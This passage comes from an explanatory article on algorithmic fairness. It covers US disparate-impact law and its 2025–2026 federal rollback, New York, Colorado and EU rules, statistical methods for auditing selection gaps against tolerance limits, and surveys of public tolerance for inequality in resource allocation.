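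The third step again raises the question of who must search for a better model. Title VII penalises an employer for refusing an alternative, but not for failing to look for one. Under the Guidelines, an employer that carries out a validation study should also investigate suitable alternatives and, if two procedures are "substantially equally valid", use the one with less adverse impact. This is close to the search during development that Black, Koepke and colleagues want from employers, although the Guidelines' version applies only once there is adverse impact to justify.

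The Guidelines and an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel differ on how effective an alternative must be before an employer has to switch to it. The opinion would require it to be "equally effective", counting cost and other burdens, and would side with the employer whenever cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Suppose an employer's model is right 79% of the time with an impact ratio of 0.60, and another is right 78.5% of the time with a ratio of 0.90. The employer should probably switch under the Guidelines, but could keep the first model under the opinion.

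The statute gives the stricter reading only weak support. The words "equally effective" do not appear in the relevant provision, and the Office's opinion adds them in square brackets. Congress referred courts to the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, one day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*, the majority opinion on which the Office relies for the phrase. But four justices had used similar language in 1988, so the point is arguable.

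### Ricci and the limits on correcting a gap

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) made it risky for an employer to correct a large gap as soon as it sees one. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters in 2003. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 38% of Black and 38% of Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, the figures were 58%, 32% and 20%. The resulting impact ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.59. No Black candidate scored high enough to be considered for the posts then open, and the city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit.

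Nineteen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. The majority held that discarding the results because of their racial pattern was intentional discrimination unless the city had "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. A ratio far below four-fifths was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

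*Ricci* set a much tighter standard than *Bushey*, where the pass rates alone justified a correction. An employer whose results fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin can now break the law by undoing them.

The decision leaves employers more freedom before a test takes place. The majority accepted that an employer may consider, at the design stage, how to give everyone a fair opportunity. For an algorithm, that favours comparing possible models during development over throwing out a ranking once candidates know about it. But it isn't settled whether choosing a model because it has a smaller racial gap counts as fair design or as a decision based on race. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strict view that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That view is hard to reconcile with the third step of the statute, which makes employers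 liable for refusing an alternative that would reduce a disparity.

### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to begin removing the theory from their regulations. In the order, Trump objected to "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, a passage the Justice Department quoted when it released the June 2026 opinion. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then did the same in its credit rules. By early August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission had also renounced disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

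The June opinion was the most far-reaching step for employment. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will use race to manage their workforce numbers. The Constitution does not let the government discriminate by race, and the Office concludes that the government also cannot pressure employers to do so. It says that a disparity should therefore count only as evidence that intentional discrimination is likely, which would keep Title VII constitutional. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would be presumed job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones could create liability.

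The pressure the argument describes is real, as New Haven's conduct shows. But the argument is less convincing as a description of the Guidelines, because the four-fifths rule exists partly so that employers need not worry about every small difference. The opinion mainly criticizes the validation study, for which it counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the method. A small employer could reasonably find that excessive, but that doesn't mean it should have to show almost nothing.

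Reading the law as a search for hidden intent works especially badly for algorithms, because a model trained on past records can disadvantage a group without anyone wanting it to. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows would ask whether any screening device measures what the job requires. Under the opinion's presumption, many employers would never have to answer that question in detail.

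The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Applicants can still bring private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). One risk is that an employer relaxes its testing because of the opinion and then faces a judge who applies the older standard.

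The EEOC has nonetheless moved quickly. On 30 June it rescinded two guidance documents nearly 40 years old. In July it proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organisations count their workers or members by race and sex (EEOC, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026).

The Guidelines are next in line to be withdrawn. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive portions of the Guidelines, with effect from January 2027.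 The proposal had gone to the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The final rule did not appear to have been published by early December, so the four-fifths rule was probably still in effect.

Even if the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, other agencies could keep applying them, and the three steps in Title VII would remain. The EEOC is unlikely to pursue an employer over a ratio of 0.50 alone, but a rejected applicant can still sue. Without the workforce reports, outsiders would also find it harder to notice a pattern worth investigating.

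The Bureau's rule covers only the credit discrimination statute. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court held in 2015 in *Inclusive Communities*. Under that ruling, the person suing must identify a policy that causes the disparity, and the policy is unlawful only if it is an "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barrier.

### Disclosure in New York, numbers in Colorado

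Some state and city rules deal with algorithms directly. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.50, provided the employer has published the figure and notified candidates.

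The city's choice of measure can also hide gaps. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. For the bell-curve test described earlier, with two groups of equal size, that gives a ratio of about 0.82. An employer that interviews only the top few per cent could lawfully publish that figure even if its actual ratio of interview rates were below 0.60.

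Colorado came closer to setting a numerical threshold. A 2021 law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft rule that would require life insurers to test for racial disparities, using applicants' names and addresses to estimate their race. If approval rates differed by at least 5 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to investigate which data were responsible. A 5% difference in premiums would also trigger an investigation.

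Colorado's draft measured approval gaps in percentage points, while the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, so the two would treat some cases in opposite ways. Under the draft, approval rates of 98% and 90% would trigger an investigation if the difference was statistically significant, but rates of 4% and 3% would not. The state's Division of Insurance adopted a rule on governance and risk management for life insurers in 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers in 2025, but it had not adopted the numerical test by late 2025.

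Other states rely on general standards. Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, evidence that an employer tested an automated system for bias, or failed to, is relevant to a discrimination claim. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Neither state specifies how large a gap is acceptable. New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging in court, covers lending and housing as well as employment.

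### Europe's "particular disadvantage"

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at "a particular disadvantage" compared with others. Such a rule is allowed if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other EU directives use the same test for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

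Under EU discrimination law, a measure can cause a "particular disadvantage" if it particularly affects people of one ethnic origin, even if the disadvantage is not serious or obvious. The EU's Court of Justice held this in *CHEZ* (2015), a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at less than two metres elsewhere.

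Earlier case law had asked whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of one sex could meet a requirement, which sounds more like a threshold. *Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that workers needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, a ratio of 0.89, which would normally pass under the US Guidelines. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap large enough to need justification, but accepted the government's justification.

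The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination, and take steps to detect and reduce them. The Act does not specify how much bias may remain. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for these systems.

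### Is a fixed number worth having?

The *Seymour-Smith* litigation shows how long a dispute can last when the law sets no numerical threshold. The two women who brought it had lost their jobs in 1991, and it took until 2000 to establish whether a ratio of 0.89 called for justification. A published threshold lets employers check their own figures in an afternoon and lets regulators compare companies. An official who investigates a ratio of 0.60 but ignores a worse one of 0.50 would have to explain why. Parties who settle lawsuits sometimes negotiate numerical limits, presumably for similar reasons.

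Nothing about the harm of unequal hiring makes 0.80 the right threshold, and US courts have questioned it as arbitrary since the 1980s. Some critics think it is too strict, because when few applicants succeed, a very small difference between groups can push the ratio below it. If scores follow a bell curve, an employer that hires 5% of one group reaches the threshold when the other group's average score is only about a tenth of a standard deviation lower. For an employer that accepts 90%, the gap in average scores can be about seven times as large before it reaches the threshold.

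An employer can also change the ratio without treating anyone more fairly. If the lender from the first example, again as an employer, attracted 100 extra applicants from the first group and refused them all, that group's selection rate would fall from 40% to 36.4%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.80 to 0.88. If it instead encouraged 200 more people from the second group to apply and accepted 20 of them, that group would have 20 more jobs, but its selection rate would fall to 28.3% and the ratio to 0.71. Judged by the ratio alone, the first employer would do better than the second, so someone also needs to examine why the ratio changed.

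The most serious objection to using a ratio is that it doesn't show what caused the gap. A ratio of 0.70 can result from a pointless credential, a sound test of a skill that one group has had less chance to learn, or a recruitment drive. The later steps of disparate-impact law are meant to distinguish these causes, so the four-fifths rule makes more sense as a reason to investigate than as a final judgment. New York City requires the ratio but not those later steps. The June opinion would keep the steps but make them so easy for employers to satisfy that the ratio would seldom matter. A ratio also can't show whether chance alone could have produced the gap, which takes a significance test.

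## How can an auditor show that a gap is too large?

Among the lender's 2,000 applicants, the gap in selection rates is exactly 8 points. But an auditor usually wants to know how the algorithm treats the wider population these applicants came from, and another 2,000 people might have produced a gap of 6 points or 10. The standard error measures this variation. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ among n₁ and n₂ applicants, it is

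√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

which comes to 2.1 points for the lender. Dividing a difference by its standard error gives a z-score. By convention, a z-score above about 1.64 is enough to show that the true gap exceeds some value, because chance would produce such a score at most 5% of the time if it didn't.

With a tolerance limit of 5 points, an auditor can ask three different things about the same 8-point gap:

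| Question | z-score, 1,000 applicants per group | z-score, 2,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any gap? | 3.7 (shown) | 5.3 (shown) |
| Is the gap above 5 points? | 1.4 (not shown) | 2.0 (shown) |
| Is the gap below 5 points? | −1.4 (not shown) | −2.0 (not shown) |

With 1,000 applicants per group, neither the auditor nor the lender can show whether the lender is over or under the limit. In an audit of this size, the observed gap must be above about 8.5 points to show a breach and below about 1.5 points to show compliance. With 10,000 applicants per group, the undecided range between those thresholds shrinks to roughly 3.9 to 6.1 points.

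### Detectable gaps and large gaps

Many fairness tests check only whether there is any gap. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose declaring a violation whenever the data rule out a gap of zero. They rightly object that a fixed threshold is the same for a group of 10 people as for one of 10,000. But their rule makes the verdict depend heavily on how much data the auditor has. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 40% and 39.5% give a z-score of 2.3 and count as a violation. With 50 per group, rates of 40% and 26% give a z-score of 1.5 and do not, though few people would consider the half-point gap more serious.

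Testing a gap against a tolerance limit separates the size of the gap from the amount of data. The significance test then shows only whether the auditor has enough data to tell which side of the limit the true gap is on.

### Who has to prove it

When the data are inconclusive, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. A test's null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares it to a legal presumption. The lender with 1,000 applicants per group passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes a breach.

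The presumption also affects what companies disclose. If an auditor presumes that a company complies, the company has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, since a small sample rarely proves anything. Reversing the presumption gives it a reason to hand over more. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, New York City's Local Law 144 calls for "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying what the auditor should presume. If auditors presume compliance and the hiring tool does comply, collecting more data will not usually produce a significant result.

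*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the company, because the company controls the algorithm. The paper uses equivalence testing, which drug regulators adopted to check that two medicines have practically the same effect. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The company passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. The lender would get this verdict, because its interval runs from 4.5 to 11.5 points.

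This can be hard on small companies. A lender with 1,000 applicants per group, selection rates near 40% and no underlying gap would pass a 5-point limit slightly less than half the time. The third verdict at least keeps an auditor from treating a failure to pass as proof that the gap is too large.

Huang and Hooker tried their method on quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for the same driver profile in 923 zip codes. After they controlled for local insurance losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, premiums were 9% to 43% higher in mostly non-white areas. Every insurer failed the test, which required meeting two limits. The first, a price ratio based on the four-fifths rule, allows premiums to be up to 25% higher. The second, as in Colorado's draft rule, caps the gap at 5% of the average premium. The insurers with the smallest gaps were well within the first limit and failed only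 the second. Because the analysis had only two controls, legitimate cost differences could explain part of the gaps.

The same study shows how much an auditor's conclusion can depend on how the standard error is calculated. A pricing algorithm always gives the same quote for the same profile, but the usual regression formulas assume that prices vary randomly. Huang and Hooker tested whether each insurer's use of local risk partly stood in for race. They found no significant effect at any insurer with the usual formula, but found one at all 34 with their corrected formula. They flagged only the 16 insurers where the effect shifted the weight on local risk by more than 10%, their threshold for an effect large enough to matter.

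### Certifying a breach

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, keep the presumption of compliance but build the tolerance limit into it. The auditor decides in advance which direction would be harmful, such as a lower selection rate for the second group, and tests

H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ against H₁: ε > ε₀

where ε is the true gap and ε₀ is the limit. (Their earlier *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, written with Zeng, also covers limits in both directions.)

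The presumption covers a range of gaps, and the risk of a false accusation varies across it. An auditor of the lender would declare a breach if the observed gap exceeded 8.5 points. That would happen 5% of the time if the true gap were exactly at the limit of 5 points, but only about 0.5% of the time if it were 3. Setting the risk at 5% for a gap at the limit therefore keeps it at or below 5% for every smaller gap, which is why Tang and colleagues calibrate the test at the boundary of the tolerated range.

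The test itself works by reweighting the data. For any candidate gap ε, it finds the most even set of weights on the individual records that makes the weighted gap equal ε. The product of those weights, L(ε), is highest at the observed gap, where all the weights are equal, and falls as ε moves away from it. The test statistic compares the best fit within the tolerated range with the best fit at any gap of zero or more:

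T = −2 log [ max L(ε) over 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ ÷ max L(ε) over ε ≥ 0 ]

If the observed gap is within the limit, the two maximums are the same and T is zero. If it is above the limit, T is roughly the square of the z-score.

When the true gap is exactly at the limit, the observed gap falls below it about half the time, so T is zero in about half of such audits. In the rest, T follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a squared z-score. To keep the overall risk of wrongly finding a breach at 5%, the auditor sets the threshold at 2.71, which a chi-squared variable exceeds 10% of the time. The lender's T is about 2.0 with 1,000 applicants per group, which is too low to show a breach, but about 3.9 with 2,000, which is high enough.

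The auditor can also report a lower confidence bound on the gap. The data show that the lender exceeded any limit below this bound, which is 4.5 points with 1,000 applicants per group and 5.5 with 2,000. Tang and colleagues treat the bound as a certificate. It is more informative than a verdict because readers can apply their own limits. For example, even the smaller audit shows that the lender exceeded a 4-point limit.

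### Screening for possible breaches

A test that guards against false accusations will miss many real breaches. If the lender's true gap is 8 points, an audit of 1,000 applicants per group would show a breach of the 5-point limit only about 40% of the time. For early warnings, where a missed breach may do more harm than an unnecessary alert, Tang and colleagues propose two screening tests.

Both tests split a group's records into two halves and pair records across the halves. The differences within pairs average zero whatever the gap is, so they reflect only chance, while the sums depend on the gap. The test statistic starts with the differences and adds evidence from the sums only when they clearly indicate a gap above the limit. The stronger test measures that evidence from zero instead of from the limit, which makes an alarm almost certain once the sums are included. With the paper's settings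 and a large sample, both tests give false alarms 5% of the time when the gap is well within the limit. When the gap is exactly at the limit, the rate is about 9% for the milder test and 13% for the stronger one.

Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people in each. They measured outcomes on a continuous scale and set the limit at a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Simulated situation | Certification test | Milder screening | Stronger screening |
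|---|---|---|---|
| No gap in any group: chance of at least one false flag | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| Every gap exactly at the limit: chance of at least one false flag | 5% | 27% | 90% |
| Every gap twice the limit: share of breaches found | 29% | 32% | 59% |

When half the groups had gaps of twice the limit and the rest had gaps exactly at the limit, the stronger screening test found 58% of the breaches and the certification test found 19%. On average, 16% of the screening test's flags were false, compared with 4% of the certification test's.

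The screening tests are probably not the best way to gain this sensitivity. Well inside the tolerated range, they use only the differences within pairs, so their alarms there are unrelated to the size of the gap. If the lender's true gap were 8 points, the stronger test would detect it about 52% of the time. An auditor who ran the certification test with a 13% risk of a false alarm at the limit would detect it about 60% of the time and raise fewer false alarms over small gaps.

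### The COMPAS certificate

Tang and colleagues also applied their tests to COMPAS, using precision, the measure its developer had relied on. With 90% confidence, the certification test found precision at least 2.51 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The screening tests gave bounds of 2.09 and 2.35 points. This is a certified breach if the limit is 1 point, but not if it is 3. Tang and colleagues take the limit as given, and their method doesn't help an auditor choose it. A breach here means that high-risk labels were more often right for Black defendants, which is consistent with the developer's claim. A certified breach therefore doesn't show that the group with the higher figure is worse off.

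The 2.51-point bound is probably too high. The method assumes that the comparison figure, here the precision for white defendants, is either known or estimated much more accurately than the gap. But in ProPublica's data, that figure comes from only 854 white defendants rated high-risk, compared with 2,174 Black ones. Allowing for uncertainty in both groups, the ordinary formula gives a lower bound of about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. A breach of a 1-point limit can then be certified at 90% but not at 95%, although Tang and colleagues certify it at both levels. The same assumption would change the lender's result, because treating the first group's 40% as exact cuts the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.5, which is enough to certify a previously unproven breach of the 5-point limit.

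In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) had already certified a gap of at least 1.87 points. Tang and colleagues present their own bound as stronger, but the two analyses used different sets of defendants. Cherian and Candès also re-estimated the comparison figure each time they resampled the data, so their bound accounts for the uncertainty in that figure.

### Small groups and many groups

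Some groups are too small for any audit to show a breach. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if an algorithm refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the auditor can show any gap. In a smaller group, every member could too easily be refused by chance. Even 35 people who each have a 90% chance of refusal would all be refused about 2.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the group would need about 72 members to show a gap of more than 5 points.

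Auditors often have to examine small groups because some gaps appear only where several traits combine. An algorithm might select men and women at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, but still select few Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that searching a large family of such subgroups for a gap is computationally equivalent to the machine-learning problem of predicting the algorithm's decisions from people's protected traits.

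The number of subgroups grows quickly as an auditor combines traits. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups from a modest list of traits that includes nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. If every subgroup's gap were exactly at the limit, testing each with a 5% risk of error would wrongly flag about 130 gaps as too large.

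The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Tang and colleagues combine with their certification test. For each group, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the gap were exactly at the limit. The auditor then ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 5%, divided by the number of groups, and flags every group up to that point. On average, at most 5% of the flags should be false.

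Tang and colleagues prove this only when the groups do not overlap and the comparison figure is already known. Their COMPAS subgroups overlap, and they calculated each subgroup's bound separately, without correcting for the number of subgroups. They report, for example, that precision for white women under 25 was at least 15.4 points below the overall average. This result is a good reason to look more closely at that subgroup, but it is weaker evidence than a single planned test would have provided.

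Cherian and Candès consider it worse to certify an unfair algorithm as fair than to flag a fair one, so they use a stricter standard for certificates. When certifying several groups, they limit the chance that even one certificate is wrong, but for flags they limit only the expected share that are false. With that share capped at 10%, they looked for COMPAS subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, and flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25. A looser standard for flags makes sense if a flag leads to an investigation, but less so if it leads directly to a fine.

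Repeated audits raise the same problem as testing multiple groups, because an auditor who keeps testing will eventually find a breach by chance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests of whether a gap exceeds a tolerance limit when data arrive over time.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* also proposes multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population before comparing it with the limit. This keeps noisy estimates for small groups from dominating the audit, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for minorities. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, however badly the algorithm treats it. Collecting more data on a group can also turn a pass into a fail by raising its share of the sample.

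Himmelreich and colleagues would instead require the same minimum accuracy for every group, which again raises the question of who bears the burden of proof. If an algorithm is right for 80% of a group of 50 people, it passes their "optimist" test for any minimum up to 89%, but passes their "pessimist" test only for minimums up to 71%. They worry that the optimist test rewards companies for not collecting data. In their experiments on benchmark datasets, scores generally rose with more data even under that test, but they also used the extra data to train the models. A company that collects data only to audit a finished model would not get that benefit.

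## How much inequality do people accept when asked?

Someone has to set a tolerance limit before an auditor can test a gap against it, and one way to look for a limit is to ask the public. Some researchers show people several ways of dividing a benefit and ask which they prefer. Others ask people what is the largest gap they would accept.

### Helping fewer people more evenly

GetCalFresh, a service from the non-profit Code for America, uses Google ads to find Californians who could apply for food aid. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults in poverty mainly speak Spanish, but under Google's default settings, Spanish speakers were only about 7% of the applicants the ads brought in. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, ran ads there in English and Spanish and found that the Spanish ads cost more per applicant.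 With a fixed budget of about $400 a day, reaching more Spanish speakers meant reaching fewer people in total.

Under the more expensive of two bidding methods, a day's budget brought in roughly these numbers:

| Budget spent on Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
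| About 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

The middle rows assume that results change in proportion to spending. The impact ratio, relative to each group's share of people in poverty, is about 0.28 in the first row and 0.56 in the second. The third row reaches parity but loses 8 of the 39 daily applicants, about a fifth.

The researchers then recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans through Prolific, an online survey panel, and kept the 1,532 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each person judged all 15 possible pairs of six ways to spend the budget. The option a person chose most often counted as their favourite. Only 626 of the participants saw trade-offs based on real advertising costs, in which one Spanish speaker cost as much to reach as either three or six English speakers. The rest saw invented versions in which the two groups cost the same to reach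 or English speakers cost more.

| Share choosing the option with the most applicants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| As their favourite of six, lower cost | 26% | 46% |
| As their favourite of six, higher cost | 27% | 48% |
| Over parity in a direct choice, lower cost | 31% | 49% |
| Over parity in a direct choice, higher cost | 37% | 58% |

Koenecke and colleagues conclude that there is broad support for giving up some efficiency to reach more Spanish speakers. The first two rows are weaker evidence for this than they look. The researchers settled ties in favour of the option with fewer Spanish speakers, so someone who tossed a coin for all 15 pairs would have ended up with the most efficient option as a favourite about 27% of the time, which is the same as the figure for Democrats. The direct choices between parity and the largest total are more informative, since coin-tossing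 would give 50% there. Democrats clearly preferred parity, while Republicans were evenly split at the lower cost and preferred the largest total at the higher one. Even then, some less efficient options did better among Republicans than the most efficient one, which means many of them wanted to narrow the gap without closing it.

Some of the apparent preference for efficiency was probably a preference for English speakers. When the researchers made English speakers the more expensive group, Republicans were still the most likely to favour the option with the most English speakers, even though that option now helped the fewest people.

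Closing the gap required giving up much less in a poll about free rides to court. People who miss a court date can end up in jail, and some miss theirs because they have no transport. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary city where 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have court dates and the Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse. Rides cost $5 a mile and the budget is $10,000. The policy that gets the most people to court adds 730 appearances and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides, an impact ratio of 0.43. Parity, which gives them half the rides, adds 710 appearances, less than 3% below the 730.

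Of 144 respondents, who matched the US population by sex, age and ethnicity, only 19% (plus or minus about 6 points) chose the policy that produced the most appearances. The most common choice was to give Black residents half the rides, but the average was 55%, so a good number of people wanted Black residents to get more rides than white residents.

The same group ran a separate poll of 136 people for *Learning to Be Fair* (2021), by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, which *Management Science* published in 2025. This time they showed the options in ascending order to some respondents and in descending order to others, so that the first option would not steer everyone the same way. The average answer was about 50% among both Democrats and Republicans, and answers varied widely within each party. The change in order or the different respondents may explain why the average was lower than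 55%.

All three surveys recorded what people liked best. A respondent who chose half the rides might also have accepted 40%, so the popularity of parity doesn't mean that people would reject any inequality.

### Putting the answers into an algorithm

An answer such as "half the rides" does not tell a computer which clients to help. In *Learning to Be Fair*, policymakers assign a value to each outcome and a price to each gap. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest score that stays within the budget:

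score = average value of outcomes − Σ λ × | average spending on the group − average spending on everyone |

The sum is over the groups, and λ is the weight given to a gap. If the only outcome of value is that a client appears in court, a λ of 0.004 means that each dollar between a group's average and the overall average counts as much as 4 missed appearances per 1,000 clients. The formula uses the absolute size of the gap, not its square, partly because this makes the search a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

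Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest finding λ by showing policymakers a series of comparisons and choosing the value that best fits their answers. In the first court poll, for example, someone who would rather give Black residents 50% of the rides than 30% accepts 20 fewer appearances to close a 20-point shortfall. If the penalty applies to shares of rides, that person values each point at no less than one appearance.

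This is only a minimum, because the penalty is zero at parity. A person who would give up 20 appearances for an equal split and a person who would give up 200 both choose 50%. No value of λ fits someone who chose 60%, since going past half loses appearances and opens a gap in the other direction. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that policymakers could set a target other than parity for each group, but they would then need to ask people what the target should be, as well as how many appearances they would give up to reach it.

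To see what the penalty does, they used records from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, where Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse. With a ride budget of $80,000 and no penalty, the most efficient policy would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. They then simulated a programme with an average budget of $5 per person, in which the algorithm had to learn whom transport would help. A λ of 0.004 reduced the shortfall in spending on Vietnamese clients from $3.36 to $2.21 under one learning method and from $2.19 to $1.21 under another.

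So the same penalty left quite different gaps, and neither was small. A tolerance limit caps the gap regardless of what must be sacrificed, whereas a penalty allows a gap to remain if closing it would require too great a sacrifice. A policymaker who wants to promise the public a maximum gap would therefore need a limit. The researchers chose the penalty of 0.004 themselves to represent a mild preference for equal spending, so nobody has yet shown that a poll can be used to set it.

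### Asking for the limit itself

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI expertise to set tolerance limits directly. (Lin Luo, the lead author, is not the Luo whose survey sorts fairness into levels of tolerance.) The researchers recruited 30 people in Glasgow, mostly graduates and mostly under 40, and analysed the answers of 26. They excluded the other four because they cared about whether the model used the right information to judge who could afford a loan, not about how its decisions affected different groups.

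Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a model that used 20 features, such as age, savings and the purpose of the loan, to rate people's credit as good or bad. Participants chose the features on which the model should be fair, picked or invented a fairness measure for each, and then answered "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" on a scale from 0% to 100%.

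Participants protected far more than the law does, choosing about six features on average. The most common choices were gender and being a foreign worker (21 participants each) and age (20), but 15 also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone. One participant called the use of telephone records "just nonsense". Sixteen participants objected to features that had nothing to do with repaying a loan, and twelve to judging people by inherent traits or social labels.

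Nobody chose equal selection rates, the measure behind the four-fifths rule. The most popular measure asks whether an applicant would get the same decision if one feature, such as age, were different and everything else stayed the same. For some of the commonest pairings, the average limits were:

| Feature | What should be equal | Participants | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | The decision if only age changes | 5 | 6% |
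| Telephone | The decision if only this changes | 6 | 4.75% |
| Foreign worker | Miss rates and false positive rates | 5 | 3.2% |
| Dependants | Selection rates among people alike in, say, savings or job | 3 | 3.5% |

Individual limits ranged from 0% to 40%. One participant allowed 40% for gender, while another set 0.5% for every feature they chose. Some participants first wanted a perfect result, then relaxed their limits when they thought about what was feasible. They tended to be stricter where they expected more harm. An earlier study of 18 lay people, *EARN Fairness* (2024), found similar disagreement. Participants set separate limits for gaps between groups, for gaps between subgroups and for the treatment of individuals, and no two gave the same set of answers. Combining such answers into one limit is a problem for social choice theory.

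Luo and colleagues describe participants' limits as stricter than those of AI experts, who commonly allow gaps of 10% or 20%. The comparison is weak because the percentages measure different things. The experts' 20% is the shortfall in selection rates that the four-fifths rule allows. The participants' 6% limit for age means that up to 6% of applicants could get a different decision if the model were given a different age group for them. A model could meet the 6% limit and still fail the four-fifths rule, for example if young applicants had much lower savings.

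The wording and design of the question also led people to give low numbers. It described any departure from the ideal as "unfairness", and participants didn't have to give up anything, say 5 points of accuracy, to lower a limit from 10% to 3%. The low averages are good evidence that people dislike unfairness in credit decisions, but they are little help in estimating how much people would give up to avoid it.

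Limits this strict would also be hard to enforce on a small sample. The participants examined results for 200 applicants. With 100 in each group and approval rates near 70%, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is about 6.5 points, which is larger than any average in the table.

### Whether people look at the gap

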